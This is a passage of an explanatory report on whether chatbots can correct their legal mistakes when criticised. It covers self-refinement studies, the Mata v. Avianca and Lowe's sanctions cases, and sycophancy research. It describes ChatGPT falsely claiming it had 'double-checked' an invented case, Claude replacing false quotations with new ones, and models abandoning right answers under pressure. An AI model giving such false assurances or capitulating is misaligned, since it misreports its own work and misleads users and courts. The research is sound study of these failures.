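In 2023 Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, with no further training or outside help. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 20% across tasks, with only modest improvements in mathematics. Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues, tested whether models could correct their own answers to reasoning problems, such as school mathematics, without new information. *RefineBench*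 (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that revision without good outside feedback often failed to improve answers consistently.

Neither paper tested legal questions, and the two conflict less than their titles suggest. Rereading its own answer gives a model everything it needs to notice clumsy wording or an unanswered part of the question, but nothing to check a misremembered fact against. Legal answers contain both kinds of fault.

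Wan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on later models, using number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two years of a mathematics competition. They compared it with their own method, Self-Thought, in which the model writes out what the task requires, including the known quantities, the constraints and the type of problem, and then solves it again without being asked to criticise its first answer.

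| Model (average % correct) | First answer | After one round of Self-Refine | After one round of Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

Self-Refine lowered the average for three of the four models because it spoiled more answers than it corrected. Self-Thought raised the average for all four. It helped most on puzzles with precise rules, such as combining four numbers to make 24, where GPT-4o-mini went from 39% to 88%. In law, the equivalent would be to ask for the elements of the claim, the jurisdiction and the facts relevant to each element before asking for a new answer. Wan and colleagues did not test this, and legal problems seldom have constraints as exact as a number puzzle's.

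RefineBench comes closer to legal work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields, and 14% are in law, including essay questions from the California Bar Exam. Each problem has a checklist with an average of about ten yes-or-no criteria. One criterion for a bar essay might be whether it discusses a particular defence. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets the criteria. Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns to improve their answers.

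Without guidance, the models improved little. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points over the five turns, to only 31.3%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points, although its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. Law was a partial exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved noticeably there on their own. This may be because an essay loses marks for every issue it omits, and a model can sometimes find an omission by rereading the question. Rereading the question would not help it correct a misstated holding.

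### Revising when the error is named

Scores rose sharply when Lee and colleagues told the models which criteria their answers had failed. Most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of almost 80 points. Small models gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved by 28.7 points. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's main difficulty was identifying what needed correction, and that it could usually make a change once told which one was needed.

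These scores show the most that an informed critique could achieve, because the feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for grading. It in effect listed the marks the models had missed. A supervising lawyer who reads a draft essay may be able to give similar feedback, but someone who uses a chatbot because she doesn't know the law usually cannot.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what feedback adds to a simple request for improvement. They started with good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each. It reversed cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number with a related one, or inverted a logical condition. These errors resemble common ways of misrepresenting a case, such as naming the wrong decision or reversing the burden of proof, but the questions were not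 legal. Gemini and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each tried to improve the faulty answers, once with feedback on the error and once without. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 examples from real conversations, using the users' own objections as feedback.

| Source of the errors | Model making the revision | Fixed without feedback (%) | Fixed with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 |
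| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 |

Feedback helped in every comparison. In the real conversations, it reduced the share of problems that Gemini left unsolved from 30% to 11%. Both revisions started from the same answer, so a lucky second attempt cannot explain the difference.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. A model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's objection, and the researchers compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. A revision could also satisfy the objection without being correct. The researchers filtered out objections that reflected only personal preference, such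 as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, but could not guarantee that the rest were right.

Gemini succeeded without feedback, while unguided revision achieved almost nothing in RefineBench. The starting answers probably account for much of the difference. In RefineBench, each model revised its own work, so the missing information or oversights that weakened its first answer could also weaken the revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini answers originally written by other models. Gemini had inserted the planted errors itself, but they were small changes to otherwise good text. Someone who objects to a chatbot's answer is asking it to revise its own work, as in RefineBench. To get closer to the other experiment, she could paste the answer into a different chatbot and ask it to find the errors, though both chatbots may lack the same legal information.

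For the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers also asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. In the real conversations, it chose the corrected one only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 54% when Qwen had. In a test with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash recognised a correction 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to make that correction itself, against 87.7% when it had not. A user who is unsure whether her objection improved an answer therefore should not rely on another chatbot to decide, since the better-written version may be the one that still contains the error.

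### When exact feedback is not enough

Even an accurate and complete critique does not guarantee a correct revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this on tasks where a simple program could list every remaining error. The models had to write texts with an exact number of words, with certain words in certain places, or with a set number of sentences and no forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported everything that was still wrong, and the model had up to eight revisions. A draft succeeded only if it met all n requirements at once:

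success = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ,

where each c is 1 if the draft meets that requirement and 0 if it does not.

Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Success did not depend only on size and price, since Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a personal computer, did at least as well as four of the seven commercially hosted systems. When models failed, they often returned to an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and the feedback changed how often they stopped repeating themselves, but did not reliably improve the final result. Moving a draft and an objection to a new chat is therefore not a dependable way to fix a model that keeps repeating itself.

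None of this involved legal knowledge, and the best models' near-perfect scores do not mean that they correct legal errors equally well. The multiplication still applies to a citation, because all four of its claims have to be true. Suppose that a user objects to an invented case, and the chatbot replaces it with a real one that supports the point but that a higher court has since overruled. The new citation's claims about existence, content and application are true, but its claim about current law is false, so the product is 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The chatbot has fixed the error the user pointed out, but the answer is still unsafe to use. No program can list all the remaining errors in a legal answer the way Jiang and colleagues' program counted words.

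Models can also resist a correct critique. *Feedback Friction* (2025), cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that models sometimes kept their wrong answers even though the critiques came from a system with access to the right ones. The study ruled out several explanations, including the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly, and the cause remains unknown. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the newest models may resist less, but the task was counting words, and a legal question may give a model a reason to prefer its first answer that counting words does not.

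### Criticism as training material

The experiments so far leave the model unchanged, but developers can also use criticism to train it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for legal tasks in *LegalDrill*, using two very small models that a law firm or bank could run on its own computers without sending confidential documents elsewhere. A small model answers a legal question, and a stronger model identifies the cause of any error, such as a misread statute or a leap in logic. The stronger model then writes two new answers, one that makes the same kind of error and one that avoids it.

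Before training on such a pair, the system checks whether it would teach the small model anything. It asks the model to rate each answer as correct or incorrect, and calculates

difficulty = score of the flawed answer − score of the sound answer.

A pair's difficulty is the small model's score for the flawed answer minus its score for the sound one. If those scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the difficulty is 0.3, and the model has wrongly rated the flawed answer higher. If the scores are reversed, the difficulty is −0.3, and the model already rates the sound answer higher. The system keeps only pairs whose difficulty is above a chosen threshold.

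With Qwen3-30B as the stronger model, training raised the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 79% to 96% on questions about consumer contracts, and from 47% to 85% on privacy policies. On tax law problems, accuracy rose only from 66% to 73%. All of these were yes-or-no questions about a document given to the model, so they did not test whether it would invent a case. Li and colleagues also had another model grade the reasoning, and on the tax problems it accepted 42% of the trained model's explanations, up from 37% before training. The trained model therefore often reached the right answer with reasoning that did not support it.

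A correction made in training benefits every later user, but the Iowa shopkeeper who pastes *Chipokas* into a chat improves only her own conversation.

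## When criticism produces false assurance or a worse answer

A user who doesn't have the court's opinion to paste into the chat may ask the chatbot whether the case it cited is real. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT answered yes and claimed to have checked. Objections have also led chatbots to replace one false quotation with another, or to drop a correct answer.

### The invented decision in *Mata v. Avianca*

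Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. The airline had gone through bankruptcy, so one of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, looked for decisions in which a bankruptcy had paused the limit. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz's firm had no account with Westlaw or Lexis, and its subscription to another legal database, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

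His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit. It did so in general terms, without citing a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. These prompts presupposed that such cases existed, much like the questions with false premises in the tests by Dahl and colleagues, and ChatGPT supplied them. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "925 F.3d 1339", supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

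Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca filed the brief on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered copies. By the time Schwartz and LoDuca responded, Schwartz had looked up *Varghese* and found nothing. He later testified that he had never thought ChatGPT could make up a case, and had supposed this one might be unpublished or hard to get. On 25 April the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated.

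The text of *Varghese* contains more inventions than its citation does. It names three real judges, but one belongs to a different appeals court. It refers to Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, then describes Anish Varghese's claim over an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Anish files for one type of bankruptcy but is later in another. The text stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion also cites other decisions that do not exist, including a *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* that shares its name with a real Supreme Court case. The lawyers told the judge they could not find *Zicherman*, but still filed the opinion that cited it.

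In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Willison (2023) tried to get a similar text by asking ChatGPT for a complete summary of *Varghese*. With the same prompt, ChatGPT sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes apologised that it could find no information about the case. He ran his test in late May, and the model may have behaved differently when Schwartz used it. But a user who asks for the text of an invented case may well get a warning on one attempt and apparent proof that the case exists on the next.

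Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. In the screenshot that Willison transcribed, ChatGPT apologises for the earlier confusion and says that "upon double-checking" it found that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and is available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. When Schwartz asked whether the other cases were fake, it replied that they were real too.

It is unclear whether this reply deceived Schwartz. In May, he swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June, he declared that he had asked only after Judge Castel's order of 4 May threatened LoDuca with sanctions. By then, he said, he already suspected that the case was false, and the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

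### Why a chatbot claims to have checked

ChatGPT's reply is an example of false assurance, a model's statement that it has checked an authority when it has not, or that a false authority is real. According to Willison, ChatGPT could not double-check anything. It could still produce the reply because a model generates a report of a check the same way it generates a citation, by predicting the next token.

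By the time Schwartz asked his question, the context probably included earlier answers that treated *Varghese* as real, which made a confirmation more likely. Willison guesses that the training text also contained many conversations in which someone asks "are you sure you are right?" and the other person says they double-checked. A person who writes that has usually checked, but a model can write it without checking. The database names are equally easy to predict, because American lawyers look for cases on Westlaw and Lexis.

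An assurance is useful only if the model gives it much less often for invented cases than for real ones. Suppose that half of the citations a user asks about are real, and that a model vouches for 95% of the real ones and 80% of the invented ones. The chance that a case is real once the model has vouched for it is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54,

or barely more than before she asked. If the model vouched for only 5% of the invented cases, the result would be 0.95. In the tests by Dahl and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was closer to the first kind of model and GPT-4 to the second. A model's own inventions are probably harder for it to reject than theirs, since whatever made a name likely enough to write may also make it likely enough to confirm.

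A chatbot with search can check a case before it replies. But it may say "I have double-checked" whether or not it searched, so the user needs to see the source it found.

### Corrections that lawyers did not read

Schwartz asked ChatGPT a question that gave it no new information. In a Louisiana case, a lawyer told the chatbot which quotations were false but still got false quotations back.

In Herbert Brooks's lawsuit against the hardware chain Lowe's, his lawyer, Paul Wilkins, used Claude to write a brief supporting a motion to keep certain evidence from the jury. A law clerk who reviewed the draft found invented quotations. According to Judge Jerry Edwards's sanctions order of 18 May 2026, much of which is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), Wilkins confronted Claude with the errors and trusted it to correct them. "Instead, Claude just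 made up more stuff", the judge wrote, and Wilkins filed the second version without reading it.

In an earlier order, *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Edwards (2026) found that the filed version of the brief contained seven quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them. Two differ from the original by one word, with "policy" instead of "purpose" in one and "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant" in the other. Others are whole phrases or sentences that the courts never wrote. The brief also cited *Tompkins v. Cyr* for a rule about evidence of earlier settlements and verdicts, but the decision does not mention that rule, and the cited page is about sanctions. All the decisions on the judge's list are real, so checking only that they exist would not have exposed any of these errors.

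Wilkins's message to Claude was an informed critique because it named the errors, but telling a model that a quotation is false does not give it the true wording. Nothing in the judge's account suggests that Wilkins pasted in the opinions. Without them or a search, Claude could only recall the wording from training or write something plausible.

Some of the law in the brief was still sound. The brief cited *Tompkins* to keep Brooks's earlier $1.26 million jury award out of the trial, and Edwards did exclude the amount, but relied on other decisions. This is the reverse of citing a real case for a wrong conclusion, and it makes failed corrections harder to notice, because a lawyer who knows that the rule is roughly right has less reason to doubt the quotation. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP news report, the judge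 fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, relied on several programs to review his work. He represented Affable Avenue, one of many businesses that the toy company Flycatcher had sued over trademarks. His June 2025 brief cited 60 cases. A lawyer for another defendant reported that at least 13 of them did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. The judge later said that a quarter of his cases did not exist, and Feldman replied that the figure was 14 out of 60.

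According to Judge Failla's *Opinion and Order* of February 2026, the lawyer said he found cases through Google and ran some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features. He said he then checked the citations with Paxton AI and finally ran the brief "through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and blamed the automated checks for adding errors that he had mistaken for corrections. Failla found this explanation incoherent and did not believe it. She concluded that he had generated the false citations with AI and never properly verified them.

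Whichever account is right, the reviews did not work as Feldman needed them to. If each of the three rounds had removed half of the remaining false citations and added none, the 14 that were left would mean there were 8 × 14 = 112 at the start, but the brief cites only 60 cases. So if Feldman did run all three rounds on the citations, the programs must have missed far more than half of the errors per round, on average, or added new ones.

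He made similar mistakes after the judge had warned him. His written response to her attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about the case, although he said he had used another AI tool, NotebookLM, to confirm his references. He then submitted a reply brief that cited a non-existent *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, and wrote that the error was introduced during "a final verification". The volume and page numbers he gave lead to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet stores. Failla entered default judgment, so Affable lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. The National Law Review (2026) reports that in October she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations.

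### Successful corrections leave no record

These cases show that a chatbot's correction can fail, but not how often. If a user objects to an invented case and the chatbot withdraws it, the case never reaches a judge. We know about the first set of false quotations in Wilkins's draft only because the second set got him into trouble. Charlotin's database also misses successful corrections. If 1,000 lawyers asked a chatbot to correct a draft and it succeeded for 950 of them, judges could see at most the 50 failures.

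Court records also contain little evidence of capitulation, in which a chatbot abandons a correct answer because the user objected. A litigant who drops a good argument because a chatbot stopped supporting it will not file that argument, so no judge will know that the chatbot was right the first time. Measuring how often either outcome occurs requires experiments in which researchers know the right answers.

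### Capitulation and justified revision

A chatbot should sometimes change its answer, as when it has cited the old test from *Vega* and a user supplies the passage from *Muldrow*. To tell a justified change from capitulation, a reader has to know which answer was right and what reason the user gave for changing it. The examples below again concern the New York employee and her transfer.

| First answer | Objection | Second answer | Outcome |
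|---|---|---|---|
| *Vega* test (wrong) | The passage from *Muldrow* | *Muldrow* rule (right) | Justified revision |
| *Vega* test (wrong) | "Are you sure?" | *Muldrow* rule (right) | Better answer, with no new evidence |
| *Muldrow* rule (right) | "I'm certain that I have to prove more than that" | *Vega* test (wrong) | Capitulation |
| *Muldrow* rule (right) | An invented 2025 decision that restores the old test | *Vega* test (wrong) | Capitulation to a fabricated authority |
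| *Vega* test (wrong) | "Are you sure?" | *Vega* test, "which I have double-checked" | False assurance |

The employee may be unable to tell these outcomes apart. In each of the first four rows, she sees a chatbot change its answer, perhaps with the same apology. In the fourth row, she may have acted in good faith if another chatbot gave her the invented decision.

### What happens when researchers object

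Researchers usually study capitulation as part of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023) describes an early test, the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answered a question, received a challenge, and then gave a final answer. The challenges included "Are you sure?", which was the mildest, "I don't think so, are you sure?", and two that cited a teacher who had called the answer wrong and a doctorate in linguistics from Berkeley. The challenges lowered the models' accuracy even though none gave a reason why the answer might be wrong.

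Laban and colleagues included only combinations of model and task in which the first answers were at least five percentage points more accurate than random guessing. If a model's first answers were random guesses, any change in accuracy after it revised them would be noise. The result therefore applies to models that initially performed better than chance on the task. The models tested are now obsolete.

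A net fall in accuracy can hide many improvements. In 2025 Fanous and colleagues introduced SycEval, which uses questions in mathematics and medicine and counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a newer test, describes SycEval's four levels of objection. The first simply contradicts the answer, the second adds a claim to expertise, the third adds a justification, and the fourth adds a fabricated citation. A lawyer who disputes a chatbot's answer by citing a case from another chatbot may unknowingly be making the fourth kind of objection.

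According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), Fanous and colleagues found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, and most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. The rate therefore does not show how often models abandoned a right answer. *FIGS* criticises the scoring because it counts a model that corrects a mistake after a valid objection the same way as one that yields to pressure without new evidence. The scoring also misses faults that do not change the answer. It would count the first four rows of the table above as sycophancy but not the last, so it would have missed ChatGPT's false assurance about *Varghese*.

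Fanous and colleagues also found that models agreed with users more often when the objection came before the answer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) explains that this pre-emptive rebuttal puts the user's view in the original question. The employee does this if she opens by saying she thinks she has to prove a materially adverse change. Schwartz's first prompt went further and told ChatGPT which conclusion to argue for. Fanous and colleagues' finding suggests that a neutral first question matters as much as the wording of any later objection.

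*Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises work by Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models were significantly more likely to give way to feedback in conversation than to the same kind of material presented as an evaluation task. In legal use, this would favour opening a new chat, pasting in both answers without saying whose they are, and asking which one the law supports. This removes some of the pressure to agree, but a model that has learned only the old legal test will still pick the wrong answer.

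Individual examples from current models conflict. In SCOTUSblog's 2025 test, ChatGPT kept to a correct answer when the writer cast doubt on it, while Wilkins's exchange with Claude led to a brief with seven false quotations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to write SycEval's four levels of objection and counts only changes from right to wrong, so improvements no longer raise the score. One test is not enough to judge a model, though. *PARROT* cites Syco-bench, which measures sycophancy in several ways, including whether a model takes the user's side and whether it accepts delusions. Scores on the different tests had correlations below 0.3, so a model that resists "Are you sure?" may still give way in other situations.

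None of these rates carries over directly to law. A model can check an objection to a sum by redoing the arithmetic, but it cannot work out by reasoning what a court decided in 1991. It may therefore have less basis for resisting a confident user's objection.

### How training on approval can teach a model to give way

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between replies. According to *Sweet Talkers*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people making such choices often preferred a reply that agreed with the user to one that truthfully corrected them. They also found that models trained on these choices to score replies often scored the agreeing reply higher.

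Even a slight preference can have a large effect. A common way of turning choices into scores assumes that

share of people who prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose the user has objected to a correct answer. In reply A the chatbot politely gives way, in reply B it stands by the answer, and 55% of raters choose A. The formula then scores A higher than B by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20. The developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, this training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.20 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that used to give way half the time would now do so about 88% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly divided.

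Giving way can also be a reasonable response, because an objection is evidence. Suppose that a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and that users object to half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. Once a user has objected, the chance that the answer is right falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

A model that learned to reconsider when users like these object would often be right to reconsider. But it usually cannot distinguish them from a user who challenges every answer as a precaution. With that user the same habit does harm, because her objection gives no information about whether the particular answer is wrong.

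Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* looks for the point in training at which sycophancy appears and, as its title suggests, questions that explanation. Sycophancy could plausibly begin before any rater is involved. If the training text contains many conversations in which a person backs down after a challenge, a model could learn to imitate them, just as Willison suggests ChatGPT learned to write that it had double-checked.

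### When the gains outweigh the losses

Whether a challenge helps on average depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the challenge repairs, and l the share of right answers that the model abandons. After the challenge, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

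new accuracy = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)r.

The same challenge can lower a strong model's accuracy even if it raises a weaker model's. Suppose that, when challenged, a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers (r = 0.3) and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones (l = 0.1). If it starts with 60 right answers out of 100, it corrects 12 and makes 6 wrong, so its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.66. If it starts with 90 right answers, it corrects 3 and makes 9 wrong, so its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

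The break-even point is where the gains, (1 − a)r, equal the losses, al. Solving for a gives

a = r ÷ (r + l),

which is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 in this example. Below that accuracy a routine challenge helps, and above it a routine challenge does harm. As models become more accurate, "Are you sure?" becomes a worse habit unless l falls as well.

Repeating the challenge does not solve this problem. If r and l stay the same each time, accuracy moves towards the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it.

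| First answer | After one challenge | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In practice the rates may change from round to round, since the model's context then includes its earlier reversals.

The formula also explains how accuracy could fall in the FlipFlop experiment while most of the changes in SycEval were improvements. Laban and colleagues excluded models that scored near chance, which had the least accuracy to lose, and their challenges gave no reasons that could help a model correct a mistake. SycEval's stronger objections included a justification. The two experiments also used different models and questions.

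An informed critique should raise r, as the experiments on feedback found. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues began with answers that already contained an error, so they could not measure how many right answers a mistaken objection would spoil. A user who confidently names an error that isn't there may well raise l. With r at 0.8 and l at 0.4, the break-even accuracy is 0.67, lower than for the bare challenge in the example above.

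The formula counts all wrong answers the same way, so ChatGPT's reply about *Varghese* and Claude's replacement of one false quotation with another are both wrong answers that stayed wrong. But a user who has received an assurance or a "corrected" version has more reason to trust the error than before she objected.

The effect of criticism also depends on which answers a user challenges. A model may be right 90% of the time overall, but if she objects only when something looks wrong, perhaps half of the answers she challenges are right. At the original rates, accuracy on those answers rises from 50% to 60%, and accuracy on the answers she leaves alone doesn't change.

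## Checking an answer against the legal sources

A user who looks up the cited case does not have to guess which answers to challenge. If she instead asks the chatbot "Are you sure?", both the answer and the defence of it come from the model. A court's published opinion exists independently of the model, so she can check the answer against it. This works only if she gets the opinion from somewhere other than the chat. The *Varghese* opinion that Steven Schwartz filed in *Mata v. Avianca* came from the same chatbot as the citation, so it could not confirm that the case existed.

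### The order of checks

Checking a citation in a fixed order saves time. The early checks take a minute or two, most of the later ones depend on their results, and a failure often makes the remaining checks unnecessary.

The user first looks for the case by typing its volume, reporter and first page into a free collection such as CourtListener or Google Scholar. If nothing comes up, she searches for the parties and the court, because a free database may hold the opinion without its Westlaw or Lexis number.

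She then compares the names, court and year with the decision she has found. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, one answer cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. A real decision begins on that page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

If the answer quotes the decision, she searches the opinion for the quotation. A few distinctive words work better than a whole sentence, because one changed word makes a long search fail. When she finds the passage, she checks the page number and whose words are quoted, since opinions also report what the parties argued, what a lower court decided and what dissenting judges thought.

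Next she reads the holding. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer that would pass every earlier check. Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, wrote that police may search a car for identification papers when the driver cannot produce any. It attributed the rule to a case called *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353. *Lopez* is real and discusses *Arturo D.*, but she would have to read it to learn that the court in *Lopez* overturned that rule.

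After that she looks up the cited case in a citator. She may also have to look up the older case that its rule comes from, because a positive symbol for the cited case is weak evidence that the rule is still good law. Lexis+ AI also described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a positive symbol in Shepard's. The test comes from an older case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

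Finally, she compares the decision's court and facts with her own situation. A decision can pass every other check and still come from a court whose decisions do not bind hers, or depend on a fact missing from her dispute.

Software does the early checks well because they consist of matching numbers, names and strings of words. Citators automate much of the search for later history. Reading a holding and comparing facts require legal judgement, and the research tools make many of their errors in these two steps.

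### How research tools err with real documents

Magesh and colleagues tested whether retrieval had solved the problem, as some publishers implied. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, claimed its product did not make up facts. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and GPT-4 without search.

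They graded every answer by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. A fourth person, grading only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

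| Tool (% of questions) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as % of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than half as many questions as Lexis+ AI, but the usual summary, "17% to 33%", makes the two look equally safe. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers, and by that measure Ask Practical Law AI does no better than Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong.

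Some errors began when the tool retrieved the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real but obscure decision by another judge in a case brought by a man named Luther. Searching for similar wording can easily lead to such mistakes, and it can also miss the legal issue. Asked whether a court should dismiss a suit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence.

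In other answers the tool had the right document but misread it. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. It said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the opinion was only reporting an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. It also wrote that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible.

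Because the tools list the documents they retrieve, the researchers could often estimate where an answer went wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. A hallucination could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the answer harder to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red warning flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. This would leave the outdated rule in the answer without its citation.

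The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates do not apply to everyday use. Thomson Reuters also disputed the result for Westlaw. According to TaxProf Blog, the company said its internal testing showed lower rates.

### Newer tests of research tools

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the 2024 test covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025. Errors have continued, though. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). That is only one brief, so it cannot establish an error rate.

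The testing company Vals AI collected answers for a more recent independent test, *VLAIR*, in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded responses from three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and practising lawyers working without generative AI. The graders did not know who or what had written each response.

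The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their cited sources. ChatGPT did better only on questions that needed the most recent information, perhaps because the legal products often search only their own databases. Average scores fell by 14 points on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not. All four AI products beat the lawyers' 69% on the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation.

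Graders could give partial credit and some products failed to respond at all, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained hallucinations. The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed one source of error. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. The Vals AI test therefore cannot show whether the current Lexis and Westlaw products have improved on their 2024 results. Companies could withdraw before publication, and some that had agreed to an earlier version of the test declined to take part in this one. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

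### Software that hunts for false citations

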